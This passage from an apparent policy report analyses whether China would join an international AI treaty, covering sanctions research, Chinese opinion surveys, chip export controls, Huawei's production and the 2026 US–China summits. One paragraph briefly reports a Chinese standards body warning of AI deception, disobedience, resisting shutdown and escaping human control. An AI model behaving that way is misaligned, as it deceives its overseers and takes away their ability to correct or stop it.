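The third measure relies on researchers' judgment of how far each side had achieved its goals. The researchers often gave the same case quite different scores, but they generally agreed on which side had done better.

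These figures show that states often comply despite their resentment, but in most of the cases the target had to do much less than an AI treaty would require. Nearly half were purely trade disputes, which a government can often settle by changing a tariff or a subsidy. Perhaps the closest parallel is the 71 cases connected with the International Criminal Court, in which the United States threatened other countries to make them sign treaties exempting Americans from prosecution. Even granting that exemption was a light duty compared with opening data centres to inspectors.

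Morgan and colleagues also found that targets gave in to 51 percent of sanctions by several states and 31 percent of sanctions by a single state. This is encouraging for a treaty, whose parties would act together. But a government probably finds partners more easily when its demand is popular or the target is weak, so having partners may not explain the whole difference.

### Threats that nobody had to carry out

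Counting only the sanctions that governments impose makes economic pressure look weaker than it is. A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede while they are still a threat, so the sanctions that governments go on to impose tend to fall on the most stubborn targets. Drezner (2003) therefore argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that most successes should come before governments impose sanctions.

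The newer dataset partly supports the argument. Counting settlements as successes, it records 576 successes, 262 at the threat stage and 314 after sanctions began. Threats succeeded in about 46 percent of the cases that never went beyond a threat, and sanctions succeeded in about 37 percent of the cases where they were imposed. This comparison makes threats look somewhat more effective than they were, because cases in which a threat failed and sanctions followed are counted only in the second group.

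There is also a bias in the other direction. Many countries have standing laws that threaten sanctions against any state that, for example, sponsors terrorism. Morgan and colleagues left out the states that such laws never affected, because counting them all as successes would have vastly overstated how well threats work. A treaty's restriction on trade with non-parties would also be a standing threat. Many states might join in the first year, but some of them would have joined without the restriction.

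For China, the threat stage ended in October 2022, when the United States imposed its chip controls. If China had been willing to change course to keep its access to the chips, it would probably have tried before the controls began or soon after, although the United States never said what change would be enough. China's behavior since then is therefore a poor guide to how other states would respond to a first warning. India, for example, joined the Montreal Protocol before the export ban took effect.

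### Why rivals concede less

Some targets of sanctions are more stubborn than others because they expect more disputes with the same opponent. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, argues that adversaries often impose sanctions on each other but rarely win concessions, while allies seldom use sanctions but can gain a lot from them. A government that expects further disputes worries that giving in now will weaken it in the next one and teach its opponent that pressure works.

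Suppose a country loses 30 points under an embargo and would lose 20 by making the concession that would end it. By conceding, it would also lose 4 points for each future dispute it expects, because its opponent will push harder. If it expects one more dispute, it would lose 24 points by conceding, so it gives in. If it expects four, it would lose 36, so it puts up with the embargo. In the notation used earlier, these future losses are part of *p*, the added drawback of joining under pressure.

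China is clearly in the second position, since it has disputes with the United States over chips, minerals and trade and can expect more. Drezner's argument implies that Washington will be most tempted to use an embargo against the country where it is least likely to work. The argument also fits the cooperative replies from Thailand and Singapore to the November 2026 chip rule, since neither expects a long series of confrontations with Washington.

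*The Sanctions Paradox* predicts that a target expecting frequent conflict will make smaller concessions, not that it will make none, so China might well accept some of a treaty's rules while resisting the rest. If the treaty settled a large part of the AI rivalry, China might also expect fewer future disputes, a benefit that ordinary sanctions seldom offer.

### How Chinese citizens react to American pressure

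A leader who gives in to foreign pressure may also lose support at home. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2022) reports three online survey experiments in China, each with about 3,000 people. Respondents rated whether China should raise or lower its own trade barriers, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher numbers favour open trade. Some respondents, chosen at random, first read that the United States had raised barriers on many foreign imports that year.

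| Survey | Change in average support for open trade | Share wanting more trade barriers, without and with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | About −0.7 | 13% and 26% |
| July and August 2019 | −0.7 | 53% and 68% |
| April and May 2021 | −0.9 | 52% and 70% |

One sentence had a fairly large effect, even though most respondents must already have known about the trade war. Support for open trade also fell by about two points between the first two surveys, after the United States sharply raised tariffs and blacklisted Huawei. In two similar experiments, reminders of American technology restrictions made people less willing to cooperate with foreign firms on technology.

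Most of the fall came from a loss of enthusiasm for trade in general, and only a small part from a wish to retaliate against the United States. If people reacted to an AI embargo in the same way, they might also become less willing to cooperate with the treaty's other members.

The second survey also suggests that neutral wording might not solve the problem. Some respondents read that American tariffs had hit all major trading partners, and others read that they had hit China hardest. Average support for open trade was 3.64 in the first group and 3.50 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

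International rules did soften the reaction. Support was 0.4 points higher among people who read about the tariffs on all partners and also learned that retaliatory tariffs would violate World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. This shows that respondents cared about China's obligations, but they might still reject an American restriction even if a treaty allowed it.

*Harnessing the Masses* (Yue 2021) tested more directly what happens when Beijing backs down. It surveyed 2,110 Chinese internet users in August 2018 and 1,398 in January 2019, about a thousand of whom had also taken the first survey. Respondents read an imaginary ending to the trade war and rated the government's strategy from 1 to 5. In one ending, the United States imposed tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods, China gave way, and the United States lifted the tariffs. In another, China stood firm and the tariffs stayed.

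In August, approval was 0.63 points lower when China gave way than when it stood firm. By January the gap had shrunk to 0.40. Yue estimates that in January, concern for China's reputation for toughness added 0.48 points to approval of standing firm, while fear of economic losses subtracted 0.20. Among the half of respondents who were less hostile to the United States, the two effects almost exactly cancelled out. These estimates depend on statistical assumptions because the experiment varied the endings people were given but not their worries. Still, they suggest conceding does less political damage at home as economic pain increases.

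*Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports a more recent poll that asked specifically about chips. It surveyed 2,506 Chinese adults between October 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-two percent wanted their government to retaliate if the United States started a trade war, even if retaliation harmed China's economy. Asked how China should respond to continued chip restrictions, 40 percent chose limiting rare-earth exports, 35 percent investing more in Chinese chips, 21 percent getting round the restrictions through other countries, and 4 percent negotiating.

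The 4 percent figure makes the public look more hostile to a deal than it is. The answers add up to 100 percent, so respondents apparently had to choose one option, and someone who chose rare earths might have wanted to use them as leverage for a better deal. In the same poll, 57 percent expected the two countries to reach a balanced trade agreement eventually, and only 5 percent expected China to make great concessions. A treaty that visibly bound the United States too would fit these expectations much better than one that looked like a Chinese surrender.

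Foreign pressure may also explain less of Chinese opinion than the experiments imply. Gueorguiev, in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, found that pessimism about cooperating with the United States reflected conditions inside China more than outside pressure.

### What opinion can tell us about Beijing's choices

The Chinese government pays attention to public opinion but does not have to follow it. In 2018 it asked the public how to respond to American tariff threats, and it later justified its own tariffs partly by citing public support. But it also influences opinion through censorship and state media, and could present joining a treaty as a diplomatic victory. Yue found that official statements became much less hawkish as the trade war escalated, which suggests that the government was making room for a settlement.

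The evidence is also limited because both sets of experiments recruited internet users, and Yue acknowledges that those respondents were richer and more urban than the population. None of the experiments described a treaty that imposed the same limits on both countries. They are reasonable evidence that giving way to Washington would be unpopular, which adds to *p*. They are much weaker evidence of whether Chinese leaders would accept that unpopularity to get chips or reduce the danger from AI.

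### The EU's carbon border charge

A current dispute between China and the European Union makes it possible to compare what a government says about a trade measure with what it does. Since January 2026 the EU has charged importers for the carbon dioxide that foreign producers emit when making steel, aluminium, cement and a few other goods. The price was €75.36 a tonne in the first quarter, according to CSIS's *The New Carbon Order*. Importers pay less if the producer has already paid a carbon price at home. Resources for the Future's *How Carbon Border Adjustments Might Drive Global Climate Policy Momentum* explains that the charge is partly meant to discourage free-riding on other countries' emission cuts.

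China has objected to the EU's carbon border charge from the start. In 2019 its vice environment minister, Zhao Yingmin, called the plan "unilateralist and protectionist". In 2021 President Xi warned against using climate action as "an excuse" for trade barriers. On 1 January 2026 the commerce ministry promised to take all necessary measures against any unfair restrictions from the charge, CGTN reported. On 1 December it invited the public to comment on whether the charge breaks trade agreements or discriminates against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China seeks public opinion on EU carbon border mechanism's impact on trade* (2026).

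Some of the complaints come from companies with practical problems. *‘It’s absurd’* (Wu, 2026) describes heavy paperwork for Chinese steel firms, and smaller producers that use greener technology often suffer most. But by the time of the CSIS study, China had not challenged the charge at the WTO, although Russia had.

Meanwhile China extended its own carbon pricing to the same industries. Its carbon market opened in July 2021 and at first covered only power generation. On 26 March 2025 the environment ministry added steel, cement and aluminium smelting, which brought in about 1,500 more companies, according to Xinhua's *China expands carbon trading market to steel, cement, aluminum smelting sectors* (2025). The change cost these companies little at first. S&P Global's *China expands compliance carbon market to steel, aluminum, and cement sectors* (2025) explains that each producer would receive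 permits for 2025 equal to its verified emissions in 2024.

Some Chinese experts told CSIS that the European charge caused this, and official documents show that at least parts of the government saw the wider carbon market as a way to respond. Local governments have also announced 30 carbon accounting platforms, many of which help exporters calculate the emissions in their products. They probably would not have hurried to do this if foreign customers had not needed the figures.

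But China already had domestic reasons to price carbon. In 2020 Xi promised that emissions would peak before 2030, and China's carbon market opened two years before the EU adopted the charge. The charge also gave China little immediate incentive, since the goods it covers made up only 0.8 percent of China's exports to the EU in 2025. Chinese officials were probably thinking about how the charge might expand. The EU plans to add about 180 products in 2028, and a Chinese government research centre estimated in 2021 that a charge on all exports could put 2.3 million manufacturing jobs at risk. The charge probably sped up and shaped a policy that China wanted anyway.

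Evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion. *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, compares 163 countries between 2014 and 2025. Countries whose trade was more exposed to the charge announced more carbon pricing policies after the EU previewed it in 2019. An extra percentage point of exposure raised the probability of adopting such a policy by about 2 percent. The effect was concentrated in high-income and upper-middle-income countries, which include China but not India.

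India has criticised the EU's carbon border charge at UN climate conferences, but its government also created the legal framework for a carbon credit market in June 2023. There is less evidence about why it did so. E3G's *Safeguarding the EU’s CBAM to strengthen global partnerships* credits the EU with easing the dispute by offering India cooperation on carbon pricing during trade talks. India also has a financial motive. Zero Carbon Analytics' *Carbon markets as a response to the EU CBAM* cites modelling in which India would keep €676 million a year that would otherwise go to Europe if its carbon price reached half of the EU's.

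### When a resented measure still brings compliance

China could respond to the carbon charge at low cost and without appearing to give in. It wrote the rules of its own carbon market, initially gave companies enough free permits, and could describe the whole policy as its own climate plan. The EU's rules already deduct a carbon price paid abroad, so China did not have to trust a European promise to lift the charge later. In the earlier formula, *c* and *p* were both small, and *q*, the believed chance of relief, was high.

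A chip embargo under a treaty would be harder to accept on almost every count.

| | Carbon border charge | Treaty embargo on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| What the government must do | Price carbon under its own law | Accept the treaty's limits and inspections |
| How relief comes | The EU deducts the carbon price already paid | Suppliers resume sales, if they keep their word |
| How compliance looks at home | A national climate policy | Joining an agreement that foreign pressure promoted |
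| What the goods mean for security | Little, for most of them | A great deal |

The sanctions research suggests that a government might join anyway, but only if it would lose more from the embargo than from the treaty's duties and expected that joining would not invite further demands. The decision would be easier if it already wanted part of what the treaty required. A Chinese government that came to fear advanced AI might accept limits for its own reasons, much as it priced carbon partly for its own reasons, while still calling the embargo unjust.

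Inspection would remain the hardest part. A carbon market requires companies to report their emissions, and EIAS's *CBAM* identifies verification and data quality as areas where China and the EU could cooperate. But records from a steel plant reveal much less about a country's military strength than records from an AI data centre. A steelmaker that doesn't want to disclose its emissions can also let the EU use a default figure, at the risk of paying more, whereas a party to the MIRI draft would have to accept inspection to keep its AI chips running.

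## What can a treaty still withhold from China or offer it?

When South Korea decided to join the Montreal Protocol, it was protecting electronics exports worth $13.5 billion a year. China has no comparable trade in advanced AI chips to protect, because the United States has kept the best ones from it since October 2022. A treaty that banned the same sales would therefore change little for China.

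Most of a treaty's leverage over China would therefore come from offering relief from existing export controls, which is harder to promise than continued trade. A country that joined the ozone treaty kept its existing trade, and its suppliers only had to keep selling. China would gain chips only if the United States lifted controls it now enforces and kept them lifted. In the earlier notation, *t*, the value of the restored trade, could be large, but *q*, the believed chance of getting it, would depend on American officials reversing their own policy.

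A treaty could still threaten China with some new losses. More governments could help close smuggling routes, or the parties could ban ordinary chips, as the MIRI draft does by default. Such a ban would be a serious threat, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to semiconductor supply shocks at 2.7 times that of the United States. But a ban that broad would also look more like containment.

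### The chips Washington allowed

The United States never cut China off from AI chips completely. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the American limits, and sold $12 billion to $15 billion worth to Chinese customers in 2024, according to *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings. In April 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American developers with a cheap and capable model, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department said it would grant the licences after all.

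In August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales in China. These sales brought in little revenue because Chinese authorities, citing security concerns, told companies not to buy Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia stopped making it.

That December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip that is still a generation behind Nvidia's best. A rule in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips bound for China had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25 percent tariff on them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that this arrangement infuriated Americans who wanted to deny Chinese AI companies computing power.

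By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made these figures public in November when it disclosed the licence applications.

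Few of these chips reached China at first. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August Beijing began approving some imports case by case. But each company had to keep most of its American allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

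On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. It did not explain why. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and described "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne.

The Chinese government was limiting purchases that Chinese companies wanted to make, although Bessent's remark could suggest that the companies did not want the chips. The size of the licence requests is evidence of demand. Reuters also reported, in a story carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would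 buy only about 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the sales or the Hong Kong figure is too high, but in both cases Beijing was limiting purchases.

### What selling access does to the safety argument

In 2022 the Commerce Department justified controls on the whole of China by saying that sellers could not reliably tell military buyers from civilian ones. In 2026 it approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military. A 25 percent tariff does not reduce any danger the chips pose in those companies' hands.

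The Commerce Department's partial answer, given to PBS News, is that applicants had to meet significant extra security requirements to qualify for case-by-case review. The department also approved only about a quarter of the chips requested, and Nvidia's best chips remained off limits. A government could honestly decide that a second-tier chip is safe enough to sell under conditions, and then tax the sale.

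But the US government changed which chips it treated as safe alongside its trade diplomacy. Trump announced the H200 decision after a summit with President Xi. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip". Meeks is a political opponent of Trump, but officials in Beijing could easily agree with him.

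The sales are also evidence against the simplest version of containment, since a government determined above all to hold China back would not have approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips. But Brookings suggests that the administration hoped Chinese companies would come to depend on second-tier American chips, neglect their own, and stay behind. If so, the United States was selling chips for the same reason it had withheld them, to protect its lead.

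China has seen export controls loosen, as in the November 2025 truce, without accepting any limits on its AI. Its negotiators might reasonably prefer to wait for the next trade deal rather than admit a treaty's inspectors.

### What China can get without a treaty

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power.

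An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100 and has more memory. The chips Washington had approved by May therefore have about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make this year.

Huawei's main difficulty is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. About a third of its 2026 chips rely on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before American controls tightened in December 2024 or have smuggled in since. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Half use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply, which suits some work but limits what the chips can do. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce the equivalent of around 1 million H100s in 2028, or about 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

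These estimates leave out other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, which compete with Huawei for the same memory. Huawei says it cannot meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China about 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all its AI computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Customs records also suggest a large trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

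Chinese companies have also trained and run models on American chips in other countries. Brookings cites reports that ByteDance and Alibaba rented these chips in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Renting them abroad was generally legal until the November 2026 rule restricted it, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not include the rented chips. It is too early to know how much computing power China will lose because of the rule.

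### Do the controls still bind?

On these figures, the controls still hold China back considerably. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reached a similar result. Even with generous assumptions about Huawei's production, it estimated that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American data center. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

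Others think the controls have mainly led China to do without American chips. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). DeepSeek optimised its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that Chinese chip production sped up while the controls were in force. The timing doesn't show that the controls caused this, since demand for AI chips was rising everywhere and China had wanted its own chip industry for years.

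Brookings compares Beijing's refusal of American chips with its earlier exclusion of foreign payment cards. China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market while its own network, UnionPay, caught up. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process a domestic payment there until 2024. Chinese merchants put up with worse service in the meantime. On this view, China is now accepting weaker AI models for a few years in exchange for a strong chip industry later.

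The two views are compatible, because the controls can give Huawei customers it would not otherwise have while denying it the memory and machines it needs to serve them. They differ mainly over how long the shortage will last. Chinese memory production is growing fast, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, so the gap in computing power would shrink only from about 200 times to 100. Brookings gives more weight to new chip designs, such as Huawei's plan to stack circuits vertically, though the first AI chip built that way isn't due until 2030.

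Relief from American restrictions should therefore remain valuable to Chinese AI companies for the rest of the decade, but it is less clear whether the Chinese government would want it.

### What relief would have to include

Beijing restricted imports of the H200 even when buying it did not require accepting inspections, so the same chips on the same uncertain terms would be a poor reward for admitting inspectors. The treaty's sponsors would have to offer something better or a more dependable supply.

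| Possible relief | What China could gain | How easily suppliers could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| More H200s | Quick help for AI companies, but more dependence on Nvidia | Easily |
| Nvidia's best chips | A tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 2.6 times Huawei's | Easily, although delivered chips would work for years |
| High-bandwidth memory | If foreign supply were ten times China's own in 2028, Huawei's output could rise elevenfold | Fairly easily, although China could stockpile |
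| Advanced chipmaking machines | Denser chips from Chinese factories, after years of work | With difficulty, once the machines were running |

Memory and chipmaking machines would suit Beijing's strategy much better than finished chips, because they would help Huawei instead of competing with it. They would also alarm the sponsors most, because if China later left the treaty, it would have a stronger chip industry than when it joined. The MIRI draft would require a departing state to remove or disable its chipmaking equipment, but that would be hard to enforce once the state had expelled the inspectors.

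The value of relief also depends on what the treaty would let China do with the chips. Under the MIRI draft, China could not use them to train a model above the treaty's limit, but it could run existing models in monitored data centres. Brookings thinks Chinese officials care more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the most advanced model. If that is right, chips for running models would still be valuable to China, and the training limit would hurt it less than it would hurt American companies.

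China would also need protection for the chips it already has. If about a third of its computing power is smuggled, declaring all of it to inspectors would mean admitting that many Chinese companies and universities have smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. When asked in November about one university's reported purchase of H200s, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said she was not aware of the situation and criticised American controls (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026).

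An amnesty would be unpopular in Washington. At the July hearing, Republican congressman Bill Huizenga attacked the Commerce Department for guidance that he said let Chinese companies keep advanced chips they had obtained by smuggling or through loopholes. But without an amnesty, China would have a strong reason to hide those chips, and the treaty would start with a false inventory.

### Why Beijing may doubt that relief would last

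The United States allowed the H20 chip, restricted it and allowed it again within about three months in 2025. Brookings argues that this led Chinese officials to expect Washington to block the H200 too if Chinese companies used it to build competitive models. Brookings infers this mostly from China's behaviour and from what other analysts say, so it is not direct evidence of what officials think. But such an expectation would explain why a government short of computing power would turn away chips that its own companies wanted.

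Events since then have strengthened the case for caution. Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 even though it still had American licences, so supplies could end even without a change of policy in Washington. Members of both parties in Congress have attacked the sales. Any president who offered China better chips, memory or machines in a treaty would face the same critics.

Chinese officials also have to consider that relief could hurt Huawei. If Alibaba and Tencent went back to Nvidia, Huawei would lose orders and engineers would have less reason to improve its software. If Washington then cut off supplies again, China would be worse off than if it had never accepted the chips. The offer would therefore have to last long enough to make up for the damage to Chinese chipmakers and the burden of inspection.

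## Does it matter which states found the agreement?

China would find an offer of chips easier to believe if it had a say in when suppliers could withdraw them. Who founds the treaty largely determines whether China has that say. The founders write the rules for admission and for relief from trade restrictions, and their choice of partners determines which states start outside the treaty and face those restrictions.

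Proposals and diplomacy so far suggest three possible starting points.

| Founders | Who would face restrictions first | Control over AI chips | Likely complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and its allies | China, and states that refuse to limit their business with it | Nearly complete | Containment of China |
| The United States and China | Any other state that stays outside | Nearly complete, including China's own chips | Two powers protecting their lead |
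| The UN or a group of middle powers | Depends on whether the two great powers join | Weak without the United States | The rules have little force |

### An agreement among American allies

A group of American allies could start enforcing restrictions quickly, because its members would already hold nearly all the chokepoints. Belfield thinks his chips agreement would probably begin this way. But this version also looks the most like containment, because China would face much the same embargo as today, imposed by much the same governments, and those governments would judge whether China had complied.

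Chinese officials would have reason to doubt the sponsors if they said China was free to join. China applied to a similar group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, in 2004, and its members never admitted it.

### An agreement between the United States and China

If China helped to found the treaty, it could hardly call the treaty containment. The MIRI draft treats China as a founder by giving both it and the United States a veto. Suspicion would then come from other countries, such as India or Brazil, which could accuse the United States and China of protecting a duopoly, as Indian and Chinese critics once accused the founders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

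They might still join more readily than they would join an American group. With China inside the treaty, the non-aligned state in the earlier example would keep its Chinese business and gain 10 points by joining instead of losing 5. Its resentment at a lower rank would have to double, from 10 points to 20, to cancel the gain. It would also have nowhere else to buy advanced chips, since Huawei would have to follow the same rules as Nvidia.

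Taiwan's status would be a serious difficulty. Most leading-edge AI chips come from the island, which Beijing claims as Chinese territory and would not accept as a party in its own right. But if Taiwan counted as a non-party, a strict trade rule would stop the Netherlands from selling it chipmaking machines. The World Trade Organization solved a similar problem in 2002 by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", so the founders could probably find an acceptable status for it. A UN treaty would need to do the same, because Taiwan is not a UN member.

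### A process led by the UN or middle powers

The ozone treaty had UN sponsorship, and the countries that made most of the chemicals took part. An AI treaty negotiated at the UN might have that sponsorship without the main producing countries. The United States has rejected centralized international control of AI, and if it stayed outside, the parties would be threatening to withhold chips designed mostly by American companies.

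Middle powers have some leverage, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Together they could in theory withhold machines or chips from both the United States and China. That would be strong evidence that they weren't trying to contain China, but it is very unlikely, because these governments depend on the United States for their security and their companies depend on American customers and technology.

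### What Chinese officials have said about an agreement

China's leaders say they want international rules for AI. MIRI's collection of statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (April 2026, updated October), includes a July 2026 speech in which President Xi called for "a consensus-based global governance framework" and for measures to "forestall loss of control". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries" and said China was ready to discuss "robust rules" with all countries at the UN. China's UN ambassador told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

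The collection has limits as evidence. MIRI wants a treaty and chose statements that encourage hope for one. Most of the officials were speaking to international audiences, where it is easy to talk about safety and cooperation. None of the statements accepts a ceiling on Chinese AI, foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres or a ban on selling chips to outsiders.

A technical document from September 2026 is somewhat better evidence that the concern is real, because it comes from a standards body, which has less reason than a diplomat to exaggerate. In it, TC260, the committee that sets China's main cybersecurity and AI standards, wrote that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" of improving itself and that its development might escape human control. The committee also listed deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models and discussed reports of models resisting shutdown.

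Some prominent Chinese scientists go further. Yi Zeng, a leading figure in China's AI safety institute, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and he signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. His views show that limits have supporters in China, but not how much influence those supporters have over Xi.

The statements do suggest what kind of agreement Beijing would prefer. They call for consensus and a central role for the UN, which would let China help write the rules. China likewise helped shape the ozone fund before it joined the Montreal Protocol. It would probably be much more willing to help found an AI treaty than to accept one that American allies had already written.

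### The case for "maximum pressure"

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, expects little from Chinese promises. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay written before the May 2026 Beijing summit, he argues that China values safety talks mainly as a way to get American technology.

McGuire's best evidence is the only formal AI dialogue between the two governments under Biden, held in 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire was well placed to know what happened, but his account is an American one. The complaints also have another possible explanation, since Chinese officials who thought the controls were meant to hold their country back would naturally raise them before discussing further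 limits.

McGuire also points to China's long refusal to accept substantive arms control with the United States. He reports that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which McGuire thinks taught American and Soviet leaders to take joint limits seriously. They agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within a year.

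He sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen its controls and hope that China behaves well, wait for an AI disaster to frighten China into cooperating, or tighten the controls until China feels so far behind that it wants limits on American AI. He recommends the third, which he calls "maximum pressure", together with talks limited to safety. He estimates that China was eight months behind and that much tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months.

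McGuire's strategy would give China a reason to negotiate, but it would also confirm much of what China suspects, because the United States would be trying to widen its lead as much as possible and would refuse to discuss the controls in the safety talks. China could not learn from those talks whether joining a treaty would bring relief from the controls, so *q*, the believed chance of access, would stay low. China might still sign, but it would do so to restrain a frightening American lead rather than to get chips.

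A larger lead could also make the United States less willing to sign. Suppose tighter controls raise its chance of winning an AI race from 65 to 85 percent. The table uses the values from Aarne and Petrie's example, where a treaty is worth 1 to each side.

| American chance of winning | Value of racing to the United States | Value of racing to China |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 85% | 1.15 | 0.20 |

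Before the pressure, both sides do better with the treaty than with the race, provided they trust each other to keep it. The pressure makes China want the treaty even more, but it leads the United States to prefer the race. The United States would still prefer the treaty if its leaders put the risk of catastrophe above about 22 percent, but the example assumes they put it at 10 percent. Maximum pressure therefore works best if American leaders are much more worried about AI than President Trump has sounded.

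### What the 2026 summits produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up repeatedly. The first official exchange on AI that year took place in September. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). McGuire had wanted safety talks kept separate from export controls, but these talks began in a forum mainly for trade.

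Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The governments agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue will be in November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement seventh of eight results. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

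On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the plan did not mention testing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Without such definitions, one side could mistake an accident with an AI system for an attack.

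Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Bessent afterwards reported an understanding on keeping humans involved in military uses of AI. It would go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. McGuire had predicted that the two countries would not give up the advantages of AI in any other military field, and they may indeed have given up little. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version would let machines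 make many smaller decisions. A commander could also approve every major strike and still rely on AI to plan it.

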